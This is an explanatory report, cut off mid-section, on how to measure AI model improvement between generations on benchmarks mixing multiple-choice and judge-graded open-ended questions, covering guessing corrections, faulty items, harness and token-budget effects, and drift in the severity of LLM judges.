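# Measuring how much AI models improve between generations on benchmarks that mix multiple-choice and graded open-ended questions

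## What a rise in a benchmark score can and cannot tell you

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks used to compare AI models. Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, release a new generation every few months and publish its benchmark scores beside those of the previous one. The difference between the scores is sometimes roughly the amount of progress, as readers usually assume, but it can also reflect changes in the questions, the marking or the test setup between the two measurements. Many benchmarks also mix multiple-choice questions with questions that a model answers in its own words, and scores on the two kinds behave differently.

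### Two kinds of question and two ways of marking

Testers call a single question or task an item. A multiple-choice item asks the model to pick from listed options, so a short program can mark the answer without interpreting it. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes infrastructure for running many existing benchmarks in one framework, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The software shuffles the answer options in a reproducible order, the model writes a letter to a file, and the software checks whether the letter matches the correct answer. However, a model that guesses at random still gets about 25% right when there are four options.

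An open-ended item requires the model to write its own answer, which may be a single number or a page of argument, and a grader then scores it. For longer answers, the benchmark's builders write a rubric, a set of criteria with point levels. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rubric might give 2 points for a correct conclusion with a gap in the reasoning and 4 for the same conclusion with complete reasoning. Blind guessing earns almost nothing on these items, and partial credit distinguishes between answers that right-or-wrong marking would score the same, but the score also depends on how the grader interprets the rubric.

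Human experts are slow and expensive graders, so benchmark builders often use a language model as the judge instead. The judge receives the question, the tested model's response, and a reference answer or rubric, and returns a mark. In the Harbor version of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the judge is OpenAI's gpt-5-mini by default, but users can choose another model. Two laboratories can therefore both report SimpleQA scores but use different judges.

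### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, is one of the best-known benchmarks with both formats. Leading models had by then passed 90% on MMLU, an older test across many school and university subjects, so it no longer distinguished between them. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), the replacement has 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. Of the questions, 24% are multiple-choice with five or more options, and the other 76% are exact-match questions, which require a specific short answer. One exact-match question asks how many paired tendons a certain small bone in hummingbirds supports. A multiple-choice question from computer science lists five classes of graphs and asks on which of them a given random process settles into a uniform distribution.

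HLE's organisers say they prohibit open-ended questions, meaning questions without one checkable answer. This report uses the term more broadly, so exact-match items still count as open-ended, because the model writes the answer and a grader must decide whether it is right. They are a narrow kind of open-ended question. HLE has no rubric with point levels and gives no partial credit.

The grader is o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) print its instructions in full in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The grader extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the official one, and returns "yes" or "no". It must not try to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. It may accept a numerical answer within "a small margin of error". A grader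 is needed mainly because a correct answer can take several forms, such as a decimal where the key has a fraction. As *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out, admitting ignorance scores zero under this scheme. A wrong answer also scores zero, so a model that always guesses will tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines to answer.

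How the organisers chose the questions matters just as much for interpreting the scores. Before a contributor could submit a question, several leading models of the time attempted it: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for questions without images. An exact-match question could be submitted only if every model got it wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for lucky guesses. Even after this filter, "Humanity's Last Exam" found higher accuracy on the multiple-choice questions than on the exact-match ones.

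The filter affected the older models' scores. The organisers used GPT-4o to help select the questions and threw out those it could answer. GPT-4o then scored 2.7%. A model that guessed blindly on the 600 or so multiple-choice items and left everything else blank would get about 120 right, or 4.8% of the whole test, if each item had five options (somewhat less with more options). GPT-5, which came later and was not used in the filter, scored 25.3%. Some of the 22.6-point difference probably reflects the selection rather than GPT-5's greater ability, though the published scores do not show how much. The consortium warns against reading much into small changes close to zero.

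### What else may have changed

A newer model can score higher because it is more capable, or because the items, the grader, the test conditions or the scale changed.

Changes to the questions are the easiest to overlook when the benchmark keeps its name. Phan and colleagues launched HLE with 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI's public leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), the organisers finalised a set of 2,500 in April 2025. They removed questions with errors that outside readers had reported and questions that a model could answer by searching the web, then replaced some of them from a reserve. They relabelled the old results "HLE-preview". Scale AI reports that models scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that scores from before and after this revision are comparable. The consortium has since announced HLE-Rolling, a version that it will update regularly.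 In September 2026 the organisers launched HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions on which the best model scores about 80%. The gap between that score and GPT-5's 25.3% is large but nearly meaningless as a measure of improvement, because the two scores come from different sets of questions.

Scores in the same table can come from different sets of questions. In the consortium's results, DeepSeek R1 scores 8.5% and o1 scores 8.0%, but R1 cannot process images, so its score covers only the text-only questions while o1's covers the full set. The same question can also become easier for later models once it is public, because it may enter their training data. The consortium therefore lists models released after HLE separately and keeps a private set of questions to check for this effect.

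A change of judge can shift a benchmark score even when the model's answers stay the same. Humanity's Last Exam used a version of o3-mini dated 31 January 2025 as its judge, and a newer judge might interpret "a small margin of error" more strictly. This doesn't affect multiple-choice items that a program marks by matching letters. In a benchmark that uses both methods, a new judge can therefore raise the open-ended score while the multiple-choice score stays the same, which looks very much like a model that has improved at writing but not in knowledge.

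Test conditions include the prompt, the tools a model may use, how much text it may produce before answering, and how many attempts it gets. SimpleQA tests factual recall, but the Harbor version lets the model use the internet, so scores on that version partly measure search ability. When the HLE consortium grouped reasoning models' answers by the number of tokens (word fragments) generated, accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Because this analysis sorted existing answers instead of testing different token limits, the fall may only mean that models write longest on the questions they cannot solve. The pattern is still a reason to check how many tokens each generation was allowed to use.

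*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) is a clearer case because it holds the models and prompts constant and varies only how attempts are counted. The benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, in groups of four closely related prompts. With a single attempt per prompt, the top five models score between 96% and 98%. All five reach 100% under a lenient count that requires only one success among several attempts, but their average drops to 85.8% when they must succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. A developer who switched from the strict count to the lenient one between generations could report a gain of about 14 points without changing the model.

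Scores also depend on the scale, meaning all the steps that turn marked answers into a published number. A benchmark's maintainers may give the open-ended part more weight than before, or replace a percentage with an index. Even if the scale stays the same, percentages limit how much change a score can show because they are bounded at 0 and 100. If a model scores 95%, its successor can gain at most 5 points, however much better it is. The usable range can be smaller still. Humanity's Last Exam estimates an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% on its public questions, so above about 85%, further gains increasingly depend on matching answers that experts dispute.

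### Ability, difficulty and the logit

A model's percentage correct depends on both the model and the test items. If one model gets 75% on an easy test and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages alone do not show which is stronger. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, therefore separates the test-taker's ability from each item's difficulty and estimates both together. Ability, usually written θ, must be inferred from the pattern of right and wrong answers, and difficulty is measured on the same scale. Leaving guessing aside, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and the chance rises as ability increases above difficulty. The theory assumes that a single ability lies behind all the answers, an assumption that data can contradict.

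The usual unit on this scale is the logit. For a probability of success p,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the logit is its natural logarithm. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1 and the logit is 0. At 75% the odds are 3 to 1 and the logit is about 1.10; at 90% they are 9 to 1 and it is about 2.20. Below 50% the logit is negative. Using logits changes which improvements look large. Going from 50% to 59% is a gain of 0.36 logits, while going from 90% to 99%, the same nine points, is a gain of 2.40, because the odds go from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1. Whether the second improvement is really more than six times the first depends on what the number is meant to measure. The logit scale has no floor or ceiling, and in the simplest item response model, a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success on every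 item by about 2.7.

The ability scale has no natural zero, so abilities from two separate analyses can look comparable when they are not. Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers have the same problem, and you can solve it by measuring the same things with both, such as freezing and boiling water. Putting scores from different tests or test versions on one scale is called linking, and the shared element used to do it is called an anchor. An anchor can be a question that appears in both versions of a benchmark or a model that took both. Testing specialists use the word "equating" only when the two versions are meant to be interchangeable.

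School and university examiners faced these problems well before AI researchers did. The US has more than 30 Advanced Placement examinations that combine multiple-choice questions with a substantial share of free-response questions, and high school students who score well can earn college credit. If one version of an exam is easier than another, students with the same knowledge can end up with different credit. *Mixed-Format Tests* (Kolen and Lee, 2016) is the fourth volume from a research programme on this problem at the University of Iowa. The College Board, which supplied the Advanced Placement data, began funding the programme in 2007. Among other things, the volume's contributors simulate how the mix of question types among the questions shared between exam versions affects the comparison. Much of their method carries over to AI, with two differences. Exam boards have far more test-takers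 to estimate from, and benchmark users can often run last year's model on this year's test if its developer still makes it available, which exam boards cannot do with last year's students.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented benchmark and two invented models, A and its successor B. The benchmark has 60 multiple-choice items with four options each, and 40 open-ended items that a judge grades from 0 to 4, for a maximum of 160 rubric points.

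| Part of the benchmark | Model A (older) | Model B (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 multiple-choice items | 45 right (75%) | 54 right (90%) |
| 40 open-ended items, 160 points | 64 points (40%) | 96 points (60%) |

B's gain in percentage points is larger on the open-ended part, 20 against 15 on the multiple-choice part. But errors fell by a larger proportion on the multiple-choice part, where wrong answers dropped 60%, from 15 to 6, while lost rubric points on the open-ended part dropped by a third, from 96 to 64. The gain in logits is also larger on the multiple-choice part, about 1.10 against 0.81. The open-ended figure stretches the definition of a logit, though, because earning 60% of the points is not the same as having a 60% chance of success.

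A single overall score is of limited use because it depends on how the items are weighted. If every item is worth one mark, with partial credit on open-ended items, A scores 61 out of 100 and B scores 78. If each rubric point is worth as much as a whole multiple-choice item, A scores 109 out of 220 and B scores 150, or about 50% and 68%. Both weightings are defensible, but neither accounts for the roughly 15 multiple-choice items that blind guessing would get right, or for the chance error in any result from 100 items. The table also doesn't show which judge gave A its 64 rubric points, or whether the same judge gave B its 96.

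## Running the test and scoring both kinds of question

The invented results for models A and B started from finished scores. Producing such scores requires deciding how the models take the test, how a program or judge scores their answers, and how to combine the two formats into one number. If any of this changes between A's test and B's, a statistical model fitted afterwards will treat the effect of the change as a difference in ability.

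### Test conditions

Each generation should be tested with the same reasoning effort and harness, as well as the same prompt, tools, number of attempts and token budget (the cap on how much text a model may read and write). Reasoning effort is a setting, often running from "none" to "max", that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The harness is the software that passes tasks to the model, carries out its tool calls and determines how much of the earlier conversation it sees.

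Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, would add the method of extracting answers and the rule for sampling the model's output. They fitted one ability scale to MMLU results from two public leaderboards that run the test differently, and the estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two. They therefore treat an ability estimate as a description of performance under a particular protocol, which is narrower than what people usually mean by "ability".

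Token budgets tend to change because newer models write more. One example is FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI increased the budget tenfold in November 2025, after models had increasingly run into the limit. It then reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Other models keep their scores from the smaller budget. This probably makes little difference to the weakest models, since a bigger budget doesn't help a model that can't start a problem, but it could matter for a model that narrowly missed selection.

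The effect of the number of attempts is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the benchmark's 48 hardest private problems, one through the web app and one on Epoch's usual setup. The model solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six. Counting a problem as solved if either run got it right raises the total to eight, or 17%.

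### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, the choice of harness changed a leading model's score by more than a third of the scale on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the model must work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The model scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction).

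The headline scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, "max" for 62.7% and "high" for 99.9%. With both at "max", the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. Effort made a large difference on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but very little on the other, where even the "none" setting reached 96.7%.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, had described the mechanism two months earlier. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,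 and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Journalists then compared the two generations using scores from different harnesses. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, points out that the widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The apparent gain was 92 points, but it was 55 when both models were scored on the Standard harness.

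Evaluators and developers disagree about whether to use the same settings for every model or the best settings for each. ARC Prize defends a shared harness as the only consistent way to compare developers, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with a minimal interface. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning retained and that its products retain it, so a test without it doesn't reflect what customers use. A fixed harness that lacks a feature can also penalise whichever generation relies on it more, in which case using the same settings is not quite neutral.

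The best-settings rule has its own bias because it reports the highest of several noisy results, which tends to rise as a developer tries more settings. Astra's adapter scores may be a small example of this, since "high" beat "max" by 1.3 points despite giving the model less room to reason. Developers also have little reason to tune a model they have replaced.

In practice, most evaluators combine identical test conditions with settings that vary by model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, promises identical conditions for all, but according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each reasoning model gets the maximum output length its developer allows, and the developer may recommend the setting that controls randomness. For its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings.

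The most informative way to measure a gain between generations is to run both models under both harnesses. For ARC-AGI-3, one of those four results is missing, because nobody has published Sol's Provider Adapter score on the unpublished games used for the other three. Sol's 38.3%, which comes from the public games and OpenAI's own harness, is a rough substitute. If it is about right, the gain with good settings for both models is a little over 60 points. Applying either rule consistently gives a gain of roughly 55 to 60 points, and the 92-point gain comes only from switching rules between the models.

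A new harness could well raise the open-ended score on a mixed benchmark and leave the multiple-choice score unchanged, because a model can lose earlier parts of the conversation during a long open-ended task but not on a multiple-choice question that takes a single exchange.

### Reading a multiple-choice answer

Scoring a multiple-choice answer is simple once a program has found the chosen letter, but models may write "B", "(B)", "the answer is B", or three paragraphs that discuss every option. Programs usually look for the letter with regular expressions, which are patterns to search for in text. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of early-literacy knowledge with both multiple-choice and short-answer items, uses six such patterns. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses five, but also has a small language model, gpt-4o-mini, read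 the response, and the model's reading takes precedence. With this kind of design, changing that model can alter the multiple-choice score too.

Evaluators disagree about how to score responses that contain no readable answer. *StemBind* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, counts them as wrong, along with responses that give several letters. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of the calculation. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* has a judge try to recover the answer and excludes the item if the judge fails. It also records which method scored each answer and reports how many went unscored, so readers can see how much the results depend on this recovery step.

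*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* gives an odd reason for excluding responses it could not parse. A manual check of 500 responses found that the parser failed on 1.3%. Of these failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in thousands of tokens, and 22% were pathological output such as endless repetition of a character. The paper excludes these responses on the grounds that they are genuine faults of the models. Exclusion makes more sense when the parser is at fault, because excluding a model's own failures inflates its score.

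The choice hardly matters at 1.3%, but it does at higher rates. Suppose that 3 of model A's 15 multiple-choice errors were responses the program could not read, while all of B's responses were readable. If unreadable responses count as wrong, A scores 45 out of 60, or 75%, and the gain is 15 percentage points. If they are excluded, A scores 45 out of 57, or 79%, and the gain shrinks to 11 points.

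### Marking an open-ended answer

Exact match is the strictest rule for scoring open-ended items, but how strict it is depends on what counts as the same answer. The judge in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* accepts differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but no synonyms. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam is more lenient and accepts, for example, small numerical differences. FrontierMath mostly avoids this problem by having the model submit a short program that returns the answer, and the submission earns 1 point or 0.

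Longer answers usually have several grading criteria, and the scorer must decide whether to give partial credit. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, about 13 per task. Artificial Analysis gives credit only when an answer meets all of a task's criteria, which magnifies gains. If a model meets each criterion 90% of the time and the criteria are independent, it meets all 13 on about 25% of tasks. At 95%, it does so on about 51%, a gain of 26 points, while partial credit would show a gain of 5. Real criteria are not independent, since a model that misreads a document fails several at once, but requiring all of them still magnifies gains.

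Some benchmarks combine the rules. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests office workflows, a model's score on a task is the percentage of objectives it completes. If it breaks a guardrail, a condition it must leave intact, it scores zero on that task. A newer model that completes more objectives but also breaks more guardrails could score the same as its predecessor.

Models A and B score 40% and 60% with partial credit, but their all-or-nothing scores can't be worked out from these totals. A's 64 points could come from 16 perfect answers and 24 that earned nothing, or from 40 partly correct answers. B's 96 points could include anywhere from 0 to 24 perfect answers. Under all-or-nothing marking, the change from A to B could therefore be anywhere from a fall of 40 percentage points to a rise of 60. Anyone who may want to compare scoring rules later needs the mark for each item.

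### Correcting for guessing

A multiple-choice score includes some luck. The standard correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share k of the items and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score is s = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

k = (s − g) / (1 − g).

With four options, g is 0.25, so A's 75% becomes 66.7% and B's 90% becomes 86.7%. The gain grows from 15 points to 20 because the correction multiplies every gain by 1/(1 − g), which is 4/3 here. With ten options, it multiplies gains by only 1.11. The chance error in the gain grows by the same factor, so the larger gain isn't stronger evidence of improvement.

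The formula's assumption is crude. A model that can rule out two of four options guesses correctly half the time, and the formula credits it with knowledge it lacks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, note that the true floor can also lie below the chance rate when a wrong option systematically attracts models. The correction takes away too much on such items, which question-writers often try to write.

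Refusals further complicate the correction for guessing, since a model that leaves an item blank has not guessed. An equivalent formula for four-option questions subtracts a third of the number wrong from the number right. For A, this gives 45 − 15/3 = 40 out of 60, the same 66.7%. If 3 of A's 15 misses were blanks, only 12 wrong answers count against it, and the score is 41 out of 60, or 68.3%.

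### Correcting for faulty items

Some items have a wrong official answer or a question that makes no sense as written. Even a perfect model cannot reach 100% on such a benchmark, and the gains of strong models look smaller than they are. If a fraction e of the items is faulty and scores zero, the corrected score is s / (1 − e), where s is the raw score. For multiple choice, correcting for guessing as well gives (s − g) / (1 − e − g), where g is the score expected from guessing. Epoch AI rescales scores for guessing and known errors before combining benchmarks.

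The first version of FrontierMath is a recent example of a benchmark with many faulty problems. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review the figure rose to 42%, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, according to the June changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The error rates were 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the changes raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

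OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which predates the repair, gives Tier 4 scores of 27.1% for GPT-5.4 and 35.4% for GPT-5.5. Dividing both by 0.60 gives 45% and 59%, which raises the gain from 8 points to about 14. Both gains represent the same improvement, four more problems solved out of 48.

The repaired benchmark provides a check on the correction. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the new Tier 4, well above the corrected 59%. The faulty problems may have been easier than the rest once repaired, but that can explain only part of the gap. GPT-5.5's earlier score of 35.4% corresponds to 17 solved problems. The repair left 41 private problems, of which at most 12 were newly fixed. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 in addition to the earlier 17, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. The rest of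 the gap must come from problems that had been sound all along, which points to chance or different test settings.

In Tiers 1–3 the error seems to run the other way. Dividing GPT-5.5's 51.7% by 0.57 gives 91%, but The Decoder reports a new top score of 87%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Models had probably been earning points on some faulty problems, so the real ceiling was higher than 57%. Rescaling is a reasonable stopgap for an old score and much better than ignoring this many errors, but if the old model is still available, running it on the repaired items is better.

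The rerun has to include every model in the comparison. When Epoch corrected one misstated Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it reran only the models that had scored above 10%, according to the changelog for the first version. Two GPT-5.2 configurations gained a point. The weaker, mostly older models had no chance to gain one, though few of them would have.

Evaluators can estimate a benchmark's errors from models' answers, even without an expert review. On a sound item, stronger models agree with the official answer more often than weaker ones do. Land and Bikel looked for the reverse pattern in the responses of 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. They checked the 200 most suspicious items against a consensus of strong language models and found 95% mislabelled, a figure that depends on those models being right.

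### Combining the two formats

The overall gain is a weighted average of the gains on the two parts. If the multiple-choice part has weight w, the gain from A to B is 15w + 20(1 − w). The scoring convention determines w.

| Convention | Weight of multiple choice | A | B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item counts equally | 60% | 61.0% | 78.0% | 17.0 |
| Each format counts for half | 50% | 57.5% | 75.0% | 17.5 |
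| Every rubric point counts as much as a multiple-choice item | 27% | 49.5% | 68.2% | 18.6 |

The differences are small here because both parts improved by similar amounts. If the score on one part had risen and the other had fallen, the weights could determine whether the newer model scored higher overall.

Published indices often set weights by subject and ignore the number of items. In the current Artificial Analysis index, 40 physics problems from the CritPt test carry 10% of the total and 3,000 factual questions carry 15%, so one CritPt problem moves the index 50 times as much as one factual question. This weighting may sensibly reflect what matters, but it also lets a handful of problems produce a visible gain. Subscores help show where a gain came from. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, breaks down the total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 into 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding,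 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. A successor could reach 30 by improving in any one of these.

Which format improved more between A and B depends on the scale used to measure improvement. This complicates interpretation, because a gain concentrated in open-ended answers would suggest better reasoning or writing, while one concentrated in multiple choice would suggest better knowledge.

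| Scale | Multiple-choice gain | Open-ended gain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentage points | 15 | 20 |
| Points after the guessing correction | 20 | 20 |
| Logits of the corrected scores | 1.18 | 0.81 |

Correcting for guessing raises the multiple-choice gain to 20 points, the same as the open-ended gain. In logits, the multiple-choice gain is larger, because logits measure the change in odds. On the corrected scores, A's odds of answering a multiple-choice item correctly are 2 to 1 and B's are 6.5 to 1, more than three times as high. On open-ended items, A's odds are 2 to 3 and B's are 3 to 2, which is 2.25 times as high.

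The tie is also fragile. If only 3 of the 60 multiple-choice items had wrong answer keys, the two corrections together would give A 71.4% and B 92.9%, a gain of 21.4 points or 1.65 logits. None of these scales is wrong, and whether equal steps on any of them mean equal gains is a question for later. A claim that one format improved more should name the scale, and it is much safer if it holds on all three.

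### Signs of trouble

If parse failure rates differ between the two generations, formatting may account for part of the gain. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often regular expressions failed to find an answer in the output of open models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the failure rate was 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-3 and 47.4% for a Llama-3 model of the same size. The stronger model can also have the higher failure rate. On GPQA, the regular expressions failed on 4.9% of responses from the 8-billion-parameter Apertus and 21.2% from the 70-billion-parameter version, so counting failures as errors would understate the larger model's gain. When the rates differ by more than a point or two, the evaluator should use a second method to extract answers from the failed responses before reporting results.

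Benchmarks may also count refusals and technical failures as wrong answers. Epoch tried each failed request to Google's Gemini 3 Pro at least ten times, then marked 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems as incorrect because it got no response. Leaving those problems out raises the score only from 19% to 20%. The loss is larger for more capable models. A model that would answer 80% correctly but fails to respond on 6% of items loses nearly 5 points. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that a model's score may drop when every available service blocks a question, but considers the effect immaterial.

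Sometimes another model answers in place of the one under test. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists a score of 60 for "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback)". *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences trigger the fallback in Fable 5. On a science-heavy benchmark, Opus 4.8 therefore earns some of Fable 5's marks, and comparing the two models partly compares Opus 4.8 with itself.

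The weights may also change between releases. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index at its launch. In August 2026 the company upgraded its grader models, and scores rose slightly across the board, with Opus 5 at 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September it changed the set of tests, dropping the multiple-choice GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it and giving more weight to tests whose questions it keeps private (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the next version of the index, 4.3, Opus 5 scored 51 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53. Astra is 2 points ahead on that version, but comparing its score with the August score for Opus 5 would make it look 10 points behind.

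## Keeping the grader the same from one generation to the next

The August upgrade of Artificial Analysis's graders was easy to spot because all the scores moved at once. A change of judge is much harder to spot when an evaluator grades an old model with one judge and its successor, months later, with another, because the difference between their scores then combines the effects of the new judge and the new model.

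For models A and B, the reported gain on the open-ended items is exactly the sum of two differences:

If an old judge grades model A and a new judge grades its successor, model B, the difference between their scores (B minus A) equals the difference under the new judge alone plus the change in A's score when the new judge replaces the old one.

The first difference on the right compares two models under one judge. The second compares two judges on the same answers, and it would remain even if B were a copy of A. In testing, a grader's severity is its general tendency to give lower scores than other graders. A less severe new judge makes the second difference positive and inflates the measured gain. A more severe one shrinks the measured gain and can turn it into an apparent loss.

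Benchmark builders usually validate a judge by reporting the correlation between its marks and those of human graders. This doesn't show whether one judge is more generous than another, because adding a constant to every mark leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose human graders give four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. A judge that gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a judge that copies the human marks both correlate perfectly with the human graders, but replacing the first judge with the second raises every mark by a point. Quadratically weighted kappa, another common statistic, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so it does fall when a judge drifts away from the human marks. But it doesn't show the direction or size of the drift.

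### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much severity varies between judges. Twelve models from four providers, including five pairs of an older and a newer model, each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination, and 1,400 English student essays from the public ASAP collection. Each model graded the essays three times, with one fixed rubric prompt per language. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data.

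ENEM essays are scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a difference of 219 points on the same essays. Yet all twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at between .47 and .56, so someone choosing a judge by correlation would have seen little difference between them.

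Two trained graders had scored each of the English essays, and their average severity differed by about 1% of the score range. The gap between the most and least severe of the eleven AI judges was 15% to 33%. This comparison overstates the difference, because the gap between the extremes of eleven judges tends to be larger than the gap between two. On a matched measure, the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human graders'.

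The human scores for ENEM came from unknown graders on websites that correct practice essays, which weakens any claim that a particular judge is harsher than "the human standard". The 219-point gap between judges doesn't depend on those scores. The essays were written by students, and all the judges ran on one cloud platform, so the gaps may differ in size for answers written by AI models.

For a comparison between generations, the version pairs matter most.

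| Older judge → newer judge | Change in the average ENEM score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would produce, and their directions differed, even within one developer's line. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .51 to .53, but the average mark fell by 133 points and kappa dropped from .36 to .25. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would shift while kappa stayed the same, but kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. An evaluator who tracks kappa would usually notice that something had changed.

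A shift of 133 points is 13% of the scale. On the invented benchmark, where open-ended items make up 40% of the item-weighted total, a shift that large would move the total by more than 5 points.

Human graders drift too, but organised programmes keep the drift small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes three successive years of a multi-state testing programme in the US. Graders became slightly stricter on some kinds of answer and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' scores was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

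Having a judge grade each answer several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation between its repeated gradings, which was already small in Sunkavalli's data. Nine of the twelve judges reached the usual threshold for consistency with one grading, and the other three needed two. Differences between repeated gradings of the same essay by the same judge accounted for 7.8% of the total variation in scores, compared with 16.7% for differences in average severity between judges and 14.3% for disagreements between judges over particular essays. Turning off the randomness in the judges' output didn't help either, as it changed average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000. Repeated grading also didn't bring the judges up to human accuracy. Measured against one trained grader, the best judge outperformed a second trained grader on only one of the four English essay sets.

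Halo is a separate problem, in which a grader's overall impression of an answer affects its scores on criteria that should be independent. Sunkavalli estimated it from the correlation that remains between a judge's criterion scores after a statistical model accounts for essay quality. When the judges and two human graders scored the same English essays, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. An initial comparison had suggested that the judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it used Portuguese essays for the judges and English ones for the people. Sunkavalli regards the comparison between judges and people as unresolved. Requesting each criterion score in a separate call cut the median halo among six cheaper judges from .31 to .16.

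If the judge is prone to halo effects, a newer model that only writes more fluently could also score higher on accuracy and completeness, and would then appear to have improved on every criterion. Scoring each criterion in a separate call is a sensible fix, but it also changes the grader, so the old scores need the same treatment as after a change of judge model.

### Three ways an upgrade can break the comparison

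Upgrading a judge can shift its average score without changing how it ranks answers, but it can also cause worse problems. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied three upgrades of open-weight judges, whose weights anyone can download and freeze: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. Each old and new version graded the same 348 machine-learning research proposals, which human reviewers had scored for soundness. Zhang and Yang registered their design in advance to test the common belief that newer judges are harsher.

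They describe the score that version v gives to an answer x as

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v).

Here z(x) stands for the qualities of the answer, such as soundness and novelty, and w_v for the weights that grader version v gives them. The offset b_v shifts everything up or down, and g_v converts the result into a mark on the scale. An upgrade can change w_v, b_v or g_v, and each change needs a different remedy.

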